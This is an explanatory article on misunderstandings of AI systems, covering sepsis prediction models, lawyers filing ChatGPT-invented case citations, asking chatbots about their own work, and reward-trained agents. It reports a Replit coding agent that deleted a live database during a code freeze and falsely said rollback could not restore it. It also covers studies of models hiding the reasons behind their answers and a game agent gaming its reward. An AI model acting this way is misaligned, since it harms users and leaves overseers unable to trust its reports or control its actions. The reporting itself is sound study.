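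Even so, most of its alerts are false. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The lowest figure, from Michigan, is barely above the 12 per cent in the 2021 study, although the new model caught nearly twice the share of cases at the same specificity. The gain was small because sepsis was less common in the new study's data. Under its definition and exclusions, 4.1 per cent of Michigan encounters involved sepsis, compared with 7 per cent in the older study. At 7 per cent, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made about 21 per cent of the alerts correct.

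One weakness of this study is that staff could see the new model's alerts. Sepsis-3 uses orders for cultures and antibiotics as part of the evidence of infection, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them can make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the new model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.89, so the improvement doesn't depend on alerts influencing the diagnosis.

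They also found no loss of performance, at least on the Sepsis-3 definition, when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 per cent of cases and flagged 21 per cent of all encounters, and about one alert in nine was correct.

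### How predictive models go wrong

A formula fitted to one group of patients may not suit another. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The original model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A higher rate of sepsis alone should have made more of the alerts right, but very sick patients have abnormal readings for many reasons, which makes sepsis harder to distinguish from other illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results for 922,754 encounters and found an average AUC of 0.65, with differences between hospitals far too large to be chance.

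A single hospital's patients can also change over time. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose sharply across 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as others. But many more people now scored above a threshold that hospitals had chosen for their 2019 patients.

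Even an accurate prediction may not improve a decision. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started them seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that perfectly predicted when the patient would meet that definition, and gave three hours' warning, would still have alerted clinicians four hours after the average time they would have started antibiotics.

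What happens after an alert also matters. Another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, estimates whether a patient's condition is about to worsen. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of a hospital system that used the score to call the emergency team automatically. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died, though other changes in care could have contributed. The revised sepsis model has no comparable evidence yet, since neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues tested whether it saves lives.

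These failures are harder to spot than a wrong rule or an invented fact. One casual worker's payslips could show that Robodebt's averaging was wrong, and a lawyer can look up a court case to check whether a chatbot invented it. But a patient who scores 4 and then develops sepsis doesn't show that the model is broken, because some patients with low scores will always fall ill. Finding these failures required tens of thousands of records, an agreed definition of sepsis and, for leakage, the exact time of each order.

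### Did hospitals misunderstand it?

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at hospitals using the model could see its full formula and all its inputs on their own systems. A doctor who knew that antibiotics raised the score could have discounted an alert that came just after she ordered them. Many doctors may not have known this, but none of the studies surveyed them about it.

But reading the formula would not have shown how accurate it was. The published performance figures were good, but they came from Epic and its partners. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* quotes the Michigan team as saying that no independent validation had appeared before theirs. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. The main thing missing was a local test. A hospital could have run one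 without understanding logistic regression, by having the model score patients for a few months without showing clinicians the scores, then comparing the scores with what happened to the patients.

Hospitals did overgeneralise, but only about a single technology. They expected an AUC measured at a few health systems to hold at their own. A buyer who thought of the product as a "risk score" rather than AI could easily have made the same mistake. Neither the Michigan team nor its critics produced evidence that the word "AI" had led hospitals to trust the product.

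The editorial that accompanied the 2021 study called logistic regression "relatively straightforward" and raised the concern that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models themselves. The label "AI" hides this difference between models. The revised model is more complex, but five health systems have since checked it in the two studies of 2026. They could do this because a test compares scores with outcomes, and this method is the same however the model calculates the scores.

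The product's name may now cause more confusion than the word "AI". Both versions are called the Epic Sepsis Model, but the first is a fixed regression formula and the second is a set of decision trees that each hospital can train on its own patients. A manager who remembers the 2021 headlines may reject the second version because of the first one's faults, while a manager who has read the 2026 results may trust a system that still runs the old formula. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

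## Court filings that cite cases a chatbot invented

In Mata v. Avianca, two New York lawyers filed a federal court brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. The case is unusually useful as evidence because one of the lawyers testified in June 2023 about what he had thought ChatGPT was. Courts have since dealt with more than 2,000 similar filings.

### What the lawyer believed

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

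Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what Schwartz did next. His firm mostly worked in state courts, and its research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT but had heard of it from the press and his family. He first asked it to argue his point, which it did without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

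Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce them. Schwartz and LoDuca handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had also written, and did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

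At the hearing, Schwartz said he had "falsely assumed" that ChatGPT "was like a super search engine". He told the judge he "just never thought" the cases "could be made up". When Avianca's lawyers could not find them, he supposed that ChatGPT had got them from somewhere and that they might be unpublished or hard to access.

This inference would have been reasonable with an ordinary search engine. A search engine may return an irrelevant or outdated page, but the page exists. Schwartz applied the same reasoning to a language model that was answering from its weights.

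Castel accepted only part of this account. Schwartz admitted that he had looked for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it. Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases until the court threatened sanctions in May, and found that he had consciously avoided learning the truth. The false belief explains why Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, but it is a much weaker explanation of why he stood by the cases for weeks after others had failed to find them.

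LoDuca signed the brief because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, not because of any belief about ChatGPT. He read it for style and grammar but looked up none of the cases. He would probably have signed it just as readily if a careless trainee had invented them.

### More than 2,000 cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such filings. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. The database held 2,334 cases from the United States and dozens of other countries by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

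Most of the filings came from people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases as of 12 October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved judges, prosecutors or expert witnesses. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives a worldwide figure of more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which had reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases when he published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

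These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The number of filings that used AI is certainly large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers examined civil lawsuits filed that year in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, and found signs of AI use in more than a third. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases.

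The number may also be falling. Charlotin has found 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the unfinished fourth, and he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. But part of the decline will probably disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in the database. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the present total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 230 of them after the year ended.

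### How a model writes a citation to nothing

American lawyers cite a decision by the volume and page where it is printed. ChatGPT cited *Varghese* as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which means a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, printed at page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series.

The ChatGPT of early 2023 had no collection of cases to search, so it generated the citation from its weights, which had been trained on text that included many real citations. Given a request for cases about airlines, the model assigns high probabilities to a surname, then "v.", then the name of an airline. A number is likely to come next, because numbers follow case names in legal writing. Many volume numbers are plausible, and the software happens to pick 925. That number becomes part of the context for everything after it. Real citations to volume 925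 carry the year 2019, so 2019 becomes the likely year. The system never checks whether the finished citation refers to a case.

Castel looked up what was really printed at the places ChatGPT had given:

| ChatGPT's citation | Real case at that place |
|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock* (3d Cir. 1999) |
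| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* (D.D.C. 2012) |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984) |

For eight of the false citations, his order gives the real case at that citation and its year. ChatGPT had the year right in all eight. Publishers fill the volumes in chronological order, so the volume number nearly determines the year. ChatGPT had the court right in only four of the eight, because a volume contains decisions from several courts. No pattern connects the parties' names to the page number, so a model can match them correctly only if its weights retain enough information about that particular citation.

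The invented opinions also looked right but lacked substance. *Varghese* named three real appeals judges, though one sat on a different circuit. The case began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a passenger's complaint about being refused a seat on an overbooked flight, while *Petersen* cited itself as a precedent.

Schwartz made matters worse by assuming in his requests that helpful cases existed. Avianca's lawyers said he had cited no existing authority for his main argument, so the right answer to "show me more cases" may have been that there were none.

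### Why training rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models so often guess when they could answer "I don't know". Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

Their argument starts with pretraining. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and false ones. Suppose that half the statements in a pile are valid and half are plausible errors, and that the model sorts them by how probable it finds each one. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

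error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − δ

The term δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and it is usually small after pretraining. The fraction is also small when there are many possible wrong answers. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and the model has no way to tell which date is right. Its error rate in sorting right dates from wrong ones is therefore about one half, and the formula puts its error rate in writing close to 100 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the page number of an obscure court decision.

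Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such gaps are, using an idea from Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that are not in the sample. So if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Unlike famous precedents, most court decisions appear in very few documents, so invented citations probably cluster around obscure points of law, such as the effect of an airline's bankruptcy on a treaty deadline.

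Whether hallucination is unavoidable depends on what counts as hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to all others. The two positions are compatible if declining to answer doesn't count as hallucinating. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models carry signals of their own uncertainty, which developers could use to make a model decline more often.

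Post-training could teach models to do this, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 per cent chance of naming the right case, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Human ratings can push in the same direction, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

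Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and deduct points for mistakes. With a 90 per cent threshold, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining scores zero. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 9, or −8 points, on average, so it is better to decline. At exactly 90 per cent, answering and declining have the same average score.

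Kalai and colleagues support this remedy with an argument about incentives. They did not train a model under the new scoring to find out how much it would help. They also put most of the blame on public tests and leaderboards, although a developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever the leaderboards reward.

### What searching changes

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and legal publishers sell assistants that search the publishers' case collections. The model can then copy a citation from a real document instead of generating one from its weights.

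But a search may find nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues note that the usual way of scoring models still rewards guessing when that happens. Even with the right documents in its context, a model may cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, or rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools that use retrieval and found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent. The rates include any answer that got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the rate of wholly invented cases was lower. Newer systems do better on some tests. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI gave ChatGPT and lawyers the same legal research questions, and ChatGPT scored 80 per cent to the lawyers' 71, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court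 Cases Across America*. Hicks describes more recent tests in which AI wrote whole briefs, and even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

Lawyers who used specialist legal tools have also filed invented cases. In entries for late April 2026, Charlotin lists LexisNexis as the tool behind seven fabricated cases in a New York filing, and its assistant Protégé as the tool behind three in a Californian one. Vaquill found that 117 of the American entries involving lawyers named a tool. About half named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. The entries do not show whether the product searched for cases before it answered, and most do not name a tool. In April 2026 a federal appeals court considered the case of a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an assistant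 from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

Checking that a case exists has become easy. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, runs a free service that checks citations against more than 18 million in its records, and it would have flagged *Varghese* at once. But someone still has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument.

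### What the public thinks a chatbot does

Schwartz's mistake is common. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked 2,301 US adults how a chatbot produces its answers. Forty-five per cent said it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent said it follows prewritten responses. Only 28 per cent said it predicts the next word. People who used chatbots regularly did no better than the others.

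Using a chatbot may not teach people how it works, because a correct answer looks the same whether it came from a database or from a model's weights. Users learn the difference only when they check an answer and find that it was invented. Still, what people say in a survey about how chatbots work is weak evidence of how they use them. Someone who chose the database answer may have had no firm opinion before being asked, and may double-check everything a chatbot writes.

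The 28 per cent gave the textbook answer, which would have helped Schwartz in early 2023. But "it only predicts words" can also mislead people about today's products. Someone who takes it literally may assume that a chatbot can't look up current sources, and so may ignore the links under an answer, which are the quickest way to check it.

The phrase is also a poor guide to which answers will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that when they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one. Both models produce text one token at a time, and Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce speech one word at a time. They attribute hallucination to facts that follow no pattern and to tests that reward guessing, an explanation that would also apply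 to a system that did not predict the next word.

The belief that a chatbot looks things up has become partly true, which makes the remaining error harder to notice. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited a non-existent case in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper's understanding that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If the newspaper is right, the prosecutor came across the invented case during a real search, whereas Schwartz had mistaken a chatbot for a search engine.

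### Did the false belief cause the filings?

There is good evidence that confusing ChatGPT with a different technology contributed to Schwartz's mistake. He testified that he believed ChatGPT could not invent cases, a belief that came from his experience with that other technology, and that he would never have submitted the cases if he had known otherwise. He had an obvious motive to plead ignorance, but he used ChatGPT as his only real source of case law, which fits his account. He thought of ChatGPT as a new website for finding things, and nothing in the testimony that Castel quotes suggests that his mistaken belief came from the name "AI".

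Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the lawyers who came later. At the time of the Mata case, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would spread widely enough to "inoculate a lot of lawyers", as he recalled in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The story did spread, and judges, ethics committees and training courses repeated the warning, but the filings continued, as Pfefferkorn observed in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Part of this rise must come from wider use of AI and from judges and opponents who now look for invented cases, so it doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect.

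*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who filed quotations that did not appear in the decisions he cited. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes lawyers whose brief cited fake cases and who then filed a corrected version containing more of them, although they had already received a specific warning about their own brief. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) quotes a judge who told a lawyer that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

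In these filings, as in LoDuca's, nobody compared the final text with the cited decisions. Haste is a likely reason, since reading the cases takes up much of the time the chatbot saved. Delegation is another, because the person who signs a brief may assume that whoever drafted it read the cases.

False beliefs may matter more among people who represent themselves, the largest group in Charlotin's database. Many of them can't afford a lawyer, and they probably have more in common with the public in the Searchlight survey than with lawyers who have taken a course on AI. The database records the tool, the errors and the outcome of each case, but not what the person believed. If Charlotin is right that better models and tools explain most of this year's decline, the number of invented cases can fall without users understanding chatbots any better.

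## Asking a chatbot about its own work

In May 2023 an instructor in Texas asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, and gave zeros based on its answers. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a user's database and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. Both men expected a chatbot to know about its own work, as a person would.

### The Texas essays

Jared Mumm, who taught an animal science class at Texas A&M University-Commerce, pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and gave a zero to those it flagged, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. The Independent's *Texas professor misuses ChatGPT and fails most of class for AI plagiarism* quotes him as writing that ChatGPT "will tell me if the program generated the content". On the Monday after the graduation ceremony, he emailed the students that everyone would get an "X", meaning incomplete.

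One student had written her essays in Google Docs and took the timestamps to Mumm as proof that the work was her own. Texas A&M University-Commerce later said that nobody had failed or been barred from graduating. It had cleared several students, and one had admitted using ChatGPT. Several others chose to write a new assignment, and their diplomas were on hold until they finished it.

Mumm had some reason to be suspicious. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) repeats a Reddit user's account that two other students had admitted using ChatGPT earlier in the term and that Mumm eventually apologised. But he gave the zeros because of ChatGPT's answers, so his false belief about the technology did direct harm. He may have expected ChatGPT to compare essays with stored texts, as plagiarism checkers do, but he didn't answer the Post's questions,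 so the source of his belief is unknown.

ChatGPT had only the pasted essay and its weights to go on, and could not see the students' conversations. OpenAI tells teachers that ChatGPT's answers when asked whether it wrote something "are random and have no basis in fact". Mumm could have learned this by pasting in a few essays written before ChatGPT existed.

### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the project's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked the agent whether it had deleted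 the database during the freeze, and it said yes and listed what it had done. When he pressed for reasons, it replied, among other things, that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database and that the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin found that the rollback worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes as something a rollback reverses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, and promised to force it to search them, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*.

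The deletion happened because the agent could write to the live database and the freeze was only an instruction, not because Lemkin trusted the agent's answers. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin complains that apps like Replit have no way to enforce a code freeze. Replit responded by separating the live database from the one used for development. The agent's false answer about the rollback could still have made a temporary loss permanent. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged that answer if he had known then what he knew now.

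### One name, many separate runs

When an instructor asks ChatGPT whether it wrote a student's essay, the model normally has no access to the student's conversation, because the service runs the model separately for each conversation. A human writer could answer the same question from memory. Some products save notes about a user for later, but those notes don't cover other people's accounts. Writing the essay also leaves no trace in the model's weights, because they don't change in use.

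A model also can't read its own weights, which carry out the calculation but don't appear in the context as text. When a model writes about itself, it draws heavily on its training text, much of which was written before the model existed, and on whatever the product's developer puts into the context. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of ten possible authors for a text. GPT-5, which was on the list, reasoned that GPT-5 wasn't real because OpenAI hadn't released it yet.

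The Replit agent combined two Claude models from Anthropic with Replit's own software. Unless Replit put its documentation into the context, the models had little information about how Replit's rollback worked. In many other systems, going back to an earlier version of the code doesn't restore the database, so the false answer may have been a reasonable guess about software in general.

Questions can also contain false premises. The AI Weirdness blog post "ChatGPT will apologize for anything" describes telling ChatGPT that it had advised hiring a giraffe as chief executive the previous month, although no such conversation had taken place.

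People ask chatbots about themselves in three main ways, and better evidence exists for each:

| Question about | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Past outputs | Did ChatGPT write this essay? | Chat logs, a document's editing history |
| Product features | Can Replit restore my database? | Documentation, or a trial |
| Reasons for an answer | Why did it leave out Einstein? | Experiments that change one thing at a time |

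### Recognising its own writing

Even without a log, a model might recognise its own style. Bai and colleagues had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, then asked every model whether it had written each one. On average, the models were right 82 per cent of the time on the shorter texts and 72 per cent on the longer ones. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90 per cent of the time. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, and guessing at random would give 10.

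The models also erred in different directions. GLM-4.5 labeled nearly half of all the texts as its own, while GPT-5 labeled almost none that way. If these rates held for student essays, an instructor who relied on GLM-4.5 would accuse about half the class and one who relied on GPT-5 would accuse almost no one, regardless of what the students had done.

Yet the networks do process their own writing differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the next token:

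H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy (H) is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. Five models were each given answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts, and every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. In a comparison of models of different sizes, the advantage on their own answers was 0.1 to 0.4 for the largest models and close to zero for the smallest.

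So the model's calculations contain a trace of authorship, and a developer might build a detector on it. But the results of Bai and colleagues show that a chatbot's "yes" is still not reliable. The trace is also an average over answers from known models, whereas an instructor has one essay that a student may have edited. Texas A&M University-Commerce announced it was working to adopt AI detection tools, but OpenAI tells teachers that its own research did not find detectors reliable enough.

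### Asking what the product can do

Documentation answers most questions about features, and a chatbot with the right page in its context can answer them about as well as the page does. This is why Masad planned to force a documentation search.

The page has to be current, though. Replit now directs users to the rollback to restore a development database. The live database has a separate recovery method that goes back 7 or 28 days, depending on the customer's plan. An agent that repeated the 2025 guide could send a user to the wrong tool.

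### Asking why it gave an answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would report what had influenced their answers. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 lists on which one item appeared more than 99 per cent of the time, as Einstein did on the list of scientists. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. Some of these sentences gave a mild reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, while others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans.

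The planted sentences worked. The expected item now appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of lists, depending on the model and the type of reason. The researchers then asked why it was missing, and counted how often the model gave the planted reason as its own:

| Model | Extreme reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

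Otherwise the models usually gave a respectable explanation, such as wanting a variety of fields. These rates are probably somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues report follow-up questions for all 30,000 planted sentences, including cases where there was no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 had still included the expected item in 26 per cent of its lists after an extreme reason and 44 per cent after a mild one.

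Hao and colleagues call the result concealment, partly because internal patterns associated with flattery and dishonesty were active during the false explanations. But they checked this only in the smallest model, and the strongest correlation with dishonesty was 0.41. The models may instead have written the kind of explanation that people usually give for such a list.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) put misleading hints beside multiple-choice questions without altering the models' reasoning. Twelve open models followed the hint to a wrong answer in 10,506 cases. In 11.8 per cent of these, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. The answer text, which is all that many users read, omitted it more than half the time. Reasoning and answer were mismatched in 94.7 per cent of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, so a finding about one model's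 candour is weak evidence about another's.

Experiments can find an influence that a chatbot's explanation leaves out. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes restarting a model many times from different points in its reasoning to find where a hint begins to shift the final answer. Users who suspect that an applicant's name affected a chatbot's assessment can run a cruder test by changing the name and asking again in several new conversations.

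### When models report their internal states correctly

The best evidence that self-reports can be accurate comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey looked for reports that would change if the internal state they describe changed. The model also had to produce these reports without inferring them from its own earlier output, since anyone reading that output could do the same.

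To test this, Lindsey planted concepts inside Claude models. While a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded these for a request such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and treated the difference as the concept of bread. He then added that difference to the activations during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

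Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported detecting one. It often reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Injecting concepts also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

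In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it described the word as intentional. Its answer depended on a real earlier state, but the second answer was still wrong because Lindsey had written the word.

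*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on open models. At one setting, Google's Gemma3-27B detected 10.8 per cent of injections with no false alarms. If researchers inject a concept in half the trials, a "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" lowers the probability only from 50 to 47 per cent.

Training affects these answers too. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. When the researchers removed an internal pattern linked to refusing requests from the post-trained model, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that models deny having thoughts partly because post-training teaches them to.

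Models also detect a change more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably name the concept. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), a separate program that read a model's activations named injected concepts much more often than the model did when asked.

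### What to believe

These experiments do not support the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. They tested whether a model could notice and name a planted concept, and Lindsey warns that even in successful trials the rest of the model's description may be invented. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning planted concepts, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed one.

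The agent's account of what it did deserves more trust than its account of why it did it. If the commands were still in its context, it could copy them, and a reader could check them against a log.

A chatbot's explanation is more useful when it mentions a hint than when it leaves one out, because the user can test the effect of a mentioned hint, but the model may have followed a hint it didn't mention. Expressions of doubt are useful in a similar way. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which chatbots overrated their own performance, and advises users to take low stated confidence as a good sign that an answer can't be trusted.

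ChatGPT's answers about the Texas essays, whether "yes" or "no," were not evidence of whether a student had cheated.

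## Agents trained by reward

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles knocking them over instead of finishing the race. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

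The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. That is roughly true of human players, who know what a race is, but the agent could learn only from the score.

### How the score taught the boat to circle

Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights after it has acted and received a reward. In a common version, the adjustment is:

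change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the action more likely

Actions that led to an above-average reward become more likely, and the others become less likely. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. The table compares two policies over two minutes of play, using numbers invented to match the 20 per cent gap. Each target is worth 10 points.

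| Policy | Targets hit | Score | Score with a 200-point prize for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the finish | 50 | 500 | 700 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 60 | 600 | 600 |

Suppose that at some stage of training the boat turns into the lagoon in one run out of ten. Its average score is then 510. A lagoon run scores 90 above that average and a racing run scores 10 below it, so the procedure makes turning into the lagoon more likely and racing less likely. After many runs, the boat ends up in the lagoon almost every time.

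The prize in the last column makes racing the better policy only while the time is short, because a boat that could circle for three minutes would score 900. More generally, points along the way, known as shaping rewards, help an agent learn before it has ever reached the finish, but they can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based" (DeepMind, 2020). Under a potential-based reward, every position has a value and the agent earns the change in value when it moves. If the value is the distance covered along the course, a boat gains 30 points by going 30 metres forward and loses them by coming back, so a full circle earns nothing.

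### Go programs that lost to weak players

In the board game Go, the reward can be winning, which is exactly what the designers want, but programs trained on it have still failed badly. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses these to look ahead. Training adjusts the network towards the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games. KataGo became far stronger than any human player.

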